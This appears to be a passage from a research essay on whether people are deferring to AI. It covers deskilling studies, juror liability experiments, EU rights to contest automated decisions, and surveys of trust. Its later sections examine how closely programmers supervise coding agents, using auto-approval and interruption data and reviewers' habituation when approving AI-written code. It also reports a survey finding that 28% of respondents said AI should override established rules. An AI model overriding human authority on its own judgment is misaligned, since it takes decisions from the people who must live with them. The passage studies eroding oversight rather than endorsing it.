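The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

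The study compared two periods without randomisation, so something other than AI may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised this caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reserves "demonstrated" for results from stronger designs and classes this kind of evidence as "signal".

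A Norwegian trial then did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients before the AI period, 39.5% during it and 36.3% after it. The experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Between the first and last phases, six of the thirteen doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

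Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the AI is gone. But their trial can't exclude a moderate lasting loss, because the data for the experienced doctors fit anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling. Detection without AI held steady in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called a reassuring signal, but added practice could have hidden deskilling there too.

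The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with about a thousand students and gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that those students did 48% better on the practice problems and 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave hints instead of answers, which largely avoided the loss.

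Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On placement tests, the gap appeared only when students were unsupervised, which is hard to explain unless they were using AI.

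The researchers then checked what students remembered, using 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which is equivalent to a drop from 70% of students answering correctly to about 64%. A decline in teaching is an unlikely explanation, because the same calculation for unsupervised tests gave an 85% rise in the odds. The estimate for supervised tests is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall, and the researchers inferred AI use rather than observing it. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS.

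Research on learning as a whole is more mixed. In a Stanford review of November 2026, students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, so how people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. Neither use helped consistently, however.

If deskilling causes a doctor to find fewer polyps, her record shows the decline, and *AI as Teammate* describes restoring her practice as a straightforward remedy in principle. But a trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier record to compare with. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that organisations are likeliest to hand AI the narrow, repetitive tasks through which beginners become experts before they hand over other work. The council was in a similar position after its planning officer retired, with nobody preparing to take over.

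Still, assessing advice and doing the task are different skills. A health minister who couldn't find a polyp can read an audit of missed cancers and see that a system is failing. None of these studies tested whether people got worse at judging AI output. Good records might make up for much of the lost individual skill, if someone keeps them and knows how to read them.

### Being willing to object

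The solicitor's warning to the councillor has some experimental support. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), American adults acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The lung cancer case showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Jurors who learned how often the AI made mistakes tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist.

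An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), varied both the AI's advice and the doctor's response. When the AI recommended standard care, mock jurors judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no comparable protection.

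Part of this blame is fair, because a flagged bleed is evidence and a radiologist should have a good reason for dismissing it. But a radiologist who rightly overrules a false alarm hears nothing more about it, while one who wrongly overrules a true alarm gives the plaintiff their strongest evidence. A doctor whose judgment is exactly as good as the system's therefore has a reason to agree with it whenever they differ. It is plausible that real doctors overrule AI less because they fear a lawsuit, but this is still a conjecture, since these experiments only measured what strangers think of a written story.

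Incentives can also reduce deference. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for being right, regardless of whom they agreed with, participants relied less on bad advice. A hospital that credited doctors for catching the AI's errors might get a similar result. Such credit would have less effect on someone who has come to believe that judging isn't her place, since she isn't weighing the downsides of objecting.

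### Having a route by which an objection counts

European law gives individuals some ways to contest automated decisions. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, it generally gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome.

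Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank whose clerk approves every refusal that a credit system recommends can say that a human decided. European regulators reply that the human involvement has to be meaningful. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder for a company to escape the rule by adding a person who defers to the system.

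The EU AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit, so that a human overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring.

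A right to human review protects people only to the extent that the reviewer judges independently. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that a supervisor with many cases and little time can end up approving the machine's recommendations without real scrutiny, because the machine supplies the framing, the options and the default. They ask whether she has the time, information and incentives to disagree. Deference among officials can therefore make a legal right ineffective even while it remains in law.

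They go on to argue that delegating to AI is worse than delegating to a doctor or lawyer, because the reasoning is opaque and nobody is liable. That goes too far, since a doctor who uses AI remains liable for her patient, as the juror experiments assume, and a user can get a second opinion from another chatbot. The argument is stronger for someone who acts on a chatbot's advice with no professional involved.

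The European rights also protect a person against a decision about her, but they give residents little help if ten years of individually defensible planning decisions seem to have spoiled their town. Those residents need elections, public inquiries and officials who can reconstruct what happened. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that procedures for contesting decisions require auditors, upkeep and institutional standing, all of which run short as institutions weaken. In its simulation, such safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but never prevent it. Those dates depend on the author's assumptions about how institutions behave and aren't forecasts, but the need for staff doesn't depend on the simulation.

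### The loop from good advice to more deference

The four parts of this capacity may also decline together. Good advice leads people to rely on the adviser more, so they practise less, their judgment weakens, and they have more reason to defer next time. People would get frustrated with an adviser that was often wrong and do the work themselves, so the danger comes mainly from systems that are usually right but occasionally wrong.

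Researchers have measured parts of this loop. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes studies of repeated legal decisions in which people's trust changed with the AI's accuracy and the timing of its errors. The ALEKS records show students practising less. Together with Bastani and colleagues' experiment, they link reduced practice to weaker skills, although the colonoscopy results leave open whether this applies to trained professionals. The last step, from weaker judgment to more deference, is mostly conjecture. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. By the last wave, only 59.1% were confident that they could verify AI help on complex tasks. But confidence is different from skill,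 and AI improved over the same period, so the survey can't show that self-doubt drove people to use it. De Jong also points out that most experiments last a single session, which is far too short to observe the whole loop.

Formal models show what would happen if all the links held. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a person by her skill s and the share of tasks d that she delegates, both between 0 and 1. With a for the AI's skill, their equations are

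rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − Δds]

rate of change of d = κd(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, her skill rises with practice on the tasks she keeps and falls with disuse on the ones she delegates, at a speed set by Δ. In the second, she delegates more when the AI's work is better than hers and less when it is worse, adjusting at a speed set by κ.

From almost every starting point, a person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or loses her skill and delegates everything. With the paper's default values, where the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2, someone exactly as skilled as the AI ends up skilled if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks, and unskilled if she starts with more. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the threshold for a person who matches it is one ninth, and for a weaker person it is the same or lower. Better AI therefore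 makes people more likely to lose their skill, and it prolongs the period in which delegating appears to benefit them.

Huang and Vishnoi found the same two outcomes when they let people learn a little from AI output or misjudge how good the AI was, but they did not fit the equations to human data. Delegating always lowers performance in the end because the model assumes that everyone without AI eventually reaches perfect skill, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If an AI system is better than any human could become, performance may never fall, even though the person's skill still disappears. She would then get excellent results but be unable to tell if their quality dropped.

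*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar loop for a whole society. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. When a doctor puts effort into a case, she learns about the patient, which helps her, and adds slightly to general knowledge, which almost entirely benefits other people. If AI supplies the knowledge of the case, she puts in less effort, and general knowledge grows more slowly. Meanwhile, existing knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

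In this model, if AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, general knowledge shrinks to nothing. The personalised advice then becomes useless too, because nobody can apply it without general knowledge. Whether people cut their effort sharply enough depends on α, where the cost of effort e is e^α/α. A society whose knowledge has almost gone stays in that state only if α is below 1.25. Above that, people keep making enough effort for knowledge to recover.

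Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort. They accept that some evidence fits the mechanism. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But the programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, or they may have spent the time they saved on harder problems and then shared the solutions. The mechanism fails if many people do the latter.

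They also dispute the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension of their model, and knowledge then settles above zero. But people's capacity to contest changes also depends on who holds the knowledge. If AI systems discover how diseases work and people stop learning about it, medical decisions may keep improving while fewer and fewer people can assess them.

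### Where the loop can reverse

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people fall into the low-skill outcome because they keep adjusting how much they delegate. If someone instead delegates a fixed 30% of her tasks, her skill settles at about 0.54 with the default values, wherever it started. A rule that doctors do some colonoscopies without AI every month would similarly constrain how much they delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a more elaborate version, in which task-assignment software tracks junior staff's progress and gives them work just beyond their current ability.

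Some employers may limit their use of AI out of self-interest, to preserve workers' skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI already outperforms a worker. Keeping her involved lowers output today but preserves skills that the firm will need if the AI fails. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly finds that more AI assistance can reduce long-run productivity when the loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain. A firm that looks far enough ahead would then limit that assistance. De Jong is less hopeful, because productivity targets leave little time for reflection and a rival can always offer a faster tool. People may also come to rely on software that prompts them to think, and become unable to reflect without it.

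Professions can slow the loop across society. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the knowledge-collapse model, explains that where training is mandatory, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. Good public forums and professional networks also help, because they let each person's effort reach more people. The summary also suggests a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personalised recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Deliberately making medical advice worse would be hard to defend to a patient, and Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible.

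### Losing a skill without losing power

Evidence of deskilling alone can't establish premise 3, because people have lost many skills in the way that sailors lost celestial navigation. Few sailors can now find their position from the stars, but hardly anyone thinks this disempowered them. Satellite navigation is more accurate, and it freed them to learn other things.

This reply is right about most skills, as celestial navigation shows. A captain whose equipment gives a false position will often find out, because the coast isn't where it appears on the screen. The equipment gives only her position, and she still decides where to go. Books and a few enthusiasts preserved the skill, so others could relearn it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite systems.

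Deference to AI is most worrying where mistakes are hard to see, where the AI helps choose the goal, and where people have forgotten what they gave up or why it mattered. A ship's crew can notice a navigation error when they see the coastline. A town that approves the wrong warehouses has no similar check, because nobody sees the town it would otherwise have become. A planning system also recommends what to do, so councillors who follow it give up some of their say in what the town should become. The US Naval Academy could reverse its decision to stop teaching celestial navigation because people there still understood what they had given up and thought it worth having.

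## Do people say they trust AI judgment more than before?

Between November 2024 and August 2026, the share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, but the share who were confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. These figures come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, the repeated survey used in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. In most other surveys, too, use has grown much faster than trust. Young Americans have become more suspicious of AI, while older Americans have become a little more hopeful about its use in medicine. About a third of US managers who use AI at work trust it over their own judgment.

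Premise 1 is that people increasingly accept AI decisions and value human judgment less. To test that with surveys, researchers must ask comparable people the same question at different times, and few have done so. The figure for managers comes from a single survey, so it could be rising, falling or steady.

### Trust over time

Gallup and Bentley University regularly ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% said it does in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup also asks how far people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Both measures have worsened since 2025, but since 2023 the first has hardly changed and the second has improved slightly.

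The change among young adults is much larger. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good went from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In the last year, the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%.

Pew Research Center found a similar age gap on medicine. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and repeated a 2022 question about using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment. Overall, 37% expected better health outcomes for patients and 36% expected worse, much as in 2022. But the share of under-30s who expected worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of over-65s who expected better ones rose by eight points to 42%. Black and Hispanic adults also became more pessimistic.

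Yam and colleagues also found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI doing such tasks in their own care, and 30% were comfortable. In December 2022, Pew had also found 60% uncomfortable, but 39% comfortable. The drop in the comfortable share may be due to a change in the answer options, since about 10% of people gave neither answer in 2026 and almost nobody did in 2022.

In the Rutgers survey, the average stayed flat because opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans offset each other. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups could use the same chatbots, so the quality of the systems can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. The reason is probably political, since the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican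 in between. If so, answers about trust partly reflect who people think is in charge of AI, and they may be a poor guide to how people treat its advice. The survey also used an online panel with quotas rather than a random sample, though it included about 5,000 people each time.

There is less evidence from outside the US, but it points the same way. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed people in 17 countries in late 2022 and again about two years later as part of a larger study. Over that period, more people used AI, but people trusted it less and worried about it more.

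*Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center, put weekly use of generative AI across six countries at 34%, up from 18% a year earlier. The next edition, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers nine countries, so a fair comparison with earlier averages has to leave out the three new ones.

This growth in use should by itself have raised trust, because users trust AI far more than non-users do. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) surveyed 1,090 US adults in November 2025. Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. In NORC's surveys, the share of adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April to 38% in November.

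If daily users, weekly users, occasional users and non-users had each trusted AI as much in April as they did in November, overall trust would have been about 43% in April, seven points below November's 50%. NORC didn't ask about trust in April, so that rise is hypothetical, and the steady confidence in the Rutgers survey is a reason to doubt it. If trust didn't rise, either many of the new users stayed wary or established users lost some of their trust. But the two surveys asked about different things, so people's trust in AI's accuracy may have risen while their confidence in its public benefits didn't.

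### AI compared with people

People can come to trust AI more without valuing human judgment less, so it helps to ask them to compare the two. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI would do various tasks better than people, worse than people or about as well. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the change went to "about as well", and the share who said "better" rose only slightly. Views on hiring recommendations barely changed. On every task that Gallup asked about in both years, Americans still tended to rate AI below people.

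This is the best survey evidence for a rise in regard for AI judgment, but the rise is small. AI also improved at all three tasks during those years, so people may just have noticed the improvement. The change could still matter for deference. Someone who thinks a chatbot is about as good as a financial adviser has little reason to pay for the adviser, and so may end up without a human opinion despite never thinking the chatbot was better.

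Young workers' trust in AI, by contrast, stayed about the same from 2025 to 2026. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. Among those with jobs, 69% put more trust in work done without AI, 28% in work done with its help and 3% in work done by AI alone. The shares were similar in 2025, when Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z* surveyed nearly 3,500 people of about the same age. Weekly use of AI was also steady, at 51%, but the share who felt excited about AI fell by 14 points to 22%.

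The same young people worry that AI will weaken their own thinking. About 42% expect it to harm their ability to think carefully about information, compared with 25% who expect it to help, and eight in ten think it at least somewhat likely that AI tools will make it harder for them to learn in future. People who fear losing an ability presumably still value it, so these answers are evidence that the young still care about human judgment, even though half of them use AI every week.

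### Who should make the decision

Most Americans don't want AI to make important decisions on its own. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised who is hired, who gets a loan or a college place, who is paroled, or who gets priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved at all.

In Pew's healthcare survey, people's willingness to rely on AI depended heavily on the stakes. Among adults, 26% would let AI translate for a patient on its own, and another 52% would accept it if a human did a final review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no role in those decisions.

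Neither survey asked what the human reviewer should do, so support for human oversight could stay high for years while the oversight became a formality. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) found that more than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would ensure safeguards such as effective human oversight.

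The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, has asked people in dozens of countries whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that slightly more people agreed in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* puts the share at nearly 38% in one of the 2025 rounds. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the project found that 36.6% agreed. Each round had about a thousand participants, so chance alone could move the result by three points either way, and these numbers are consistent with no change.

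The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project's year-end review, *Democracy and AI*, attaches the 58% to the question about better decisions, but this conflicts with the project's other reports and is probably a mistake. People can trust a chatbot more than a politician because they think very little of the politician. That fits the pattern of deferred trust, in which people turn to AI because they distrust the humans available.

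Few people who think AI would make better decisions than their politicians would choose to have it decide for them. The ninth round asked people how they would most like community decisions handled. About half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, 8.4% chose a human who decides for them, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. So about nine in ten of the people who rated AI above their politicians must have preferred another arrangement, even if everyone who chose to have an AI decide was among them.

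The project then asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, but 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely endorsed reason was that humans are the ones who have to live with the result. Of all the survey questions, this one comes closest to measuring people's values about agency, because it separates who has the right to decide from who decides better. The answers suggest that many people could come to see AI as wiser than themselves and still think it is their place to decide.

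The participants come from an online recruitment service and 67% are under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. Asking people which arrangement they like best also reveals little about what they would tolerate. In the same round, given a choice between a longer meeting in person and an AI that quickly applies existing rules, 33.0% preferred the AI. In that round, 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments. In an earlier round, 28% agreed that AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. The project's researchers expect that attitudes may change, and warn that handing decisions to AI could become the default.

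In the *AI Sentiment Study* (2026) by EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, 16% of respondents worldwide said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. Respondents were most open to this for familiar, low-risk tasks such as applying discounts at checkout.

### Managers who trust AI over themselves

People with authority over others report the most trust in AI. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of workers who managed nobody. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that executives were also more than twice as likely as workers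 to say they trusted AI over a colleague who knew the subject.

Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks differences in their work are part of the explanation. AI is good at the summaries and general answers that leaders need, while their staff deal with specific problems that expose its gaps. Executives may therefore be using AI for the tasks it does best, in which case their trust may be sensible, or they may see fewer of its errors. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measured how much people said they trust AI, not whether the advice was good or whether they followed it. The question also covered work decisions in general, so a manager who would trust AI over herself on a point of tax law, but never on whom to promote, has no obvious way to answer.

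Executives claimed to be more careful as well. About 81% said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet they were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake, which is plausible but hard to confirm from a survey. The two results are compatible, since people who are short of time can check an answer and rely on it even though they still don't trust it.

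These claims about checking seem to conflict with the KPMG and Melbourne study. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that most employees in that study used AI regularly but admitted using its results at work without fact-checking them. Much of the conflict may come from how the questions were worded. Someone who usually checks, but skipped it twice last week, could truthfully tell Charter that she usually checks and tell another survey that she has used unchecked output. People probably also overstate how much they check, so records of what they do are better evidence.

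Charter's figures don't show a trend, and neither does combining them with older ones. Batchelder mentions 2025 research by SAP, a business software company, in which 74% of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice. Charter's lower figure of 32.8% doesn't show that trust has fallen, because SAP compared AI with other people and Charter compared it with the executive's own judgment. Most executives may trust their own judgment more than that of their colleagues or friends.

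Rank still matters for disempowerment, because executives' decisions bind other people. Elliott describes a finance chief who puts a marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on it, trusting the tool over a colleague who spent weeks on the work. The marketing chief may not defer to AI at all, but she now has to rebut ChatGPT's output as well as persuade her colleague. Deference by a third of managers could therefore weaken other people's ability to contest decisions more than deference by a third of the general public would.

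Education and income show a similar pattern. In the NORC survey, 61% of people with a bachelor's degree had at least some trust in AI information, compared with 41% of those with a high school education or less. In Pew's survey, 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults. People who view AI favorably are not mainly those who lack the means to judge for themselves. Educated people may be better at spotting bad advice, which would make their trust less risky, but they also hold most of the positions where someone could object to such advice.

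### Why people use AI they don't trust

Wide use of AI seems to conflict with low trust in it partly because researchers count the middle answer differently. NORC counted people with "some" trust in AI information as trusting it, and half of Americans qualified. HRD's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* describes a survey in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI information only some of the time or hardly ever, and presents this as a serious trust problem. Someone who finds chatbots right often enough to be useful, but not always, might count as trusting in the first survey and distrusting in the second. That attitude is reasonable, and someone who holds it would use AI often but check anything important.

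The Collective Intelligence Project found over three rounds that people trusted their chatbots to act in their best interests but didn't trust AI companies to do what is right. Gallup's falling figures concern businesses and society at large. Someone can believe that AI will destroy jobs and that its makers are reckless, and still rely on a chatbot's advice about a rash. General pessimism about AI is therefore weak evidence against rising deference.

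Many people also have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed Americans said their job requires it. Pew found that 72% of adults think it is extremely or very important for healthcare providers to tell them when AI is used (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*), but 53% feel they have little or no control over its use in their care (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*). If hospitals and employers decide whether to use AI, reliance on it can grow a great deal without anyone's attitude changing. People would then lose some of their influence while still caring about it, so a survey of values would miss their disempowerment.

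Finally, people judge AI against alternatives that many of them also distrust. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report 2026. The University of Oxford reports that trust in news fell to 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015, while weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. Those users chose to get news this way, so comparing their 44% with the general public's 37% makes AI look more trusted, relative to news, than it is. Still, if trust in journalists, politicians and other human sources keeps falling, people could come to depend on AI more without trusting it more than they do now.

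How much people value deciding for themselves is much harder to track, because repeated surveys mostly ask about trust, performance or harm. A councillor might trust AI no more than she did in 2023 but no longer see weighing up a planning file as her job. Researchers could detect such a change by putting the Collective Intelligence Project's question about a more accurate AI to similar people every year. If the share who say AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under fell well below 65.8%, that would be much more direct evidence for premise 1 than any rise in trust.

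## Are people checking AI output less?

The software that programmers use to run AI agents logs what they approve and when they step in, so there is a detailed record of how closely they supervise the agents. Public archives of code review are another record that doesn't depend on people describing their own habits. Both show people doing less of certain kinds of checking than they used to, or than less experienced people do. But it's much harder to tell whether people have become less careful, because the AI has been improving at the same time.

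### Automatic approval in Claude Code

The largest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code writes code, edits files and runs commands for programmers, who could approve each action or let all of them go ahead automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

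Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and next stopping.

Anthropic thinks people who switch off approval requests are changing how they supervise. A more pessimistic reading is that they get tired of being asked and stop reading the requests before eventually switching them off. People who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse the next step. Once they let it run, they have to watch it and interrupt when it goes wrong. Anthropic therefore takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene.

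The interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they look. If people interrupted only when automatic approval was on, and always at the same rate, doubling the share of such sessions from 20% to 40% would double interruptions from 5% of turns to 10%, which is close to what Anthropic observed. So experienced users may be watching no more closely than beginners who have automatic approval on. On the same assumption, they aren't watching much less closely either, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading.

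Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. That could be sensible, since the typical turn lasts about 45 seconds and may need no correction.

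Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also started with manual approval as the default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting their settings. Programmers can test finished software before releasing it, so they may skip checking the individual steps and still check the result. A lawyer or doctor often can't do this, because checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it.

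Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Automatic approval became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, so a later rise in its use partly reflects the company's choice and is a worse measure of what users want.

### Experience and calendar time

The rise from 20% to 40% compares people with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't show that the whole population is checking less each year. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026, when Anthropic published the study, must have averaged about five a day. These people may have liked delegating from the start, and people who didn't may have stopped using the tool long before reaching 750 sessions. Part of the difference could therefore come from which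 users continued.

The average rate of automatic approval can fall even if every user relies on it more with practice. Suppose half of all users are new and use automatic approval in 20% of sessions, while the other half are experienced and use it in 40%. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the average is 30%. If enough newcomers then join to double the number of users, the average falls to 25%, although nobody has started checking more. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

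Anthropic's data also show how long the agent ran per turn at different dates. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The median barely changed, so the increase was in the small share of turns where people let the agent run for far longer.

The clearest decline over time was among Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have been watching just as closely but had fewer failures to correct.

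### Fewer errors to find

Counting corrections can't show whether people are checking AI output less, because the count also depends on how many faults the output contains. Suppose 100 pieces of AI-written code contain 20 faults, and a reviewer catches 80% of them. She corrects 16 and misses 4. A year later, the AI has improved and 100 pieces contain only 5 faults, but she has become less attentive and catches 40%. She corrects 2 and misses 3. Her corrections have fallen to an eighth of what they were, while the share of faults she catches has halved and one fewer fault gets through.

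The lost vigilance would matter if the AI got worse again. With 20 faults and a 40% catch rate, she would miss 12, three times as many as at the start. The catch rate is therefore the number to track for the argument about disempowerment, even in years when the results are good.

There is fairly good evidence that coding agents have improved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and success rates rose. Some of that fall reflects a change in how people use the agent, since the share of sessions for writing and data analysis roughly doubled. Claude judged the success of its own sessions from the transcripts, though the strictest measure required outside evidence, such as passing tests.

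The same study makes it harder to treat delegation as a sign that people have lost control. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. People who showed the most expertise in a task delegated the most work. Each of their instructions led Claude to take about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice.

Researchers could plant known faults in AI output and measure what share people catch as they gain experience. Companies could also trace faults discovered later to whoever approved the output. Either method would show whether a rise in approvals came from better agents or less attentive reviewers, which approval rates alone can't do.

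### Reviews of AI-written code

In open-source software projects, someone usually reviews a proposed change before it is added. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. The rise was larger between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, from 27.9% to 42.4%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.
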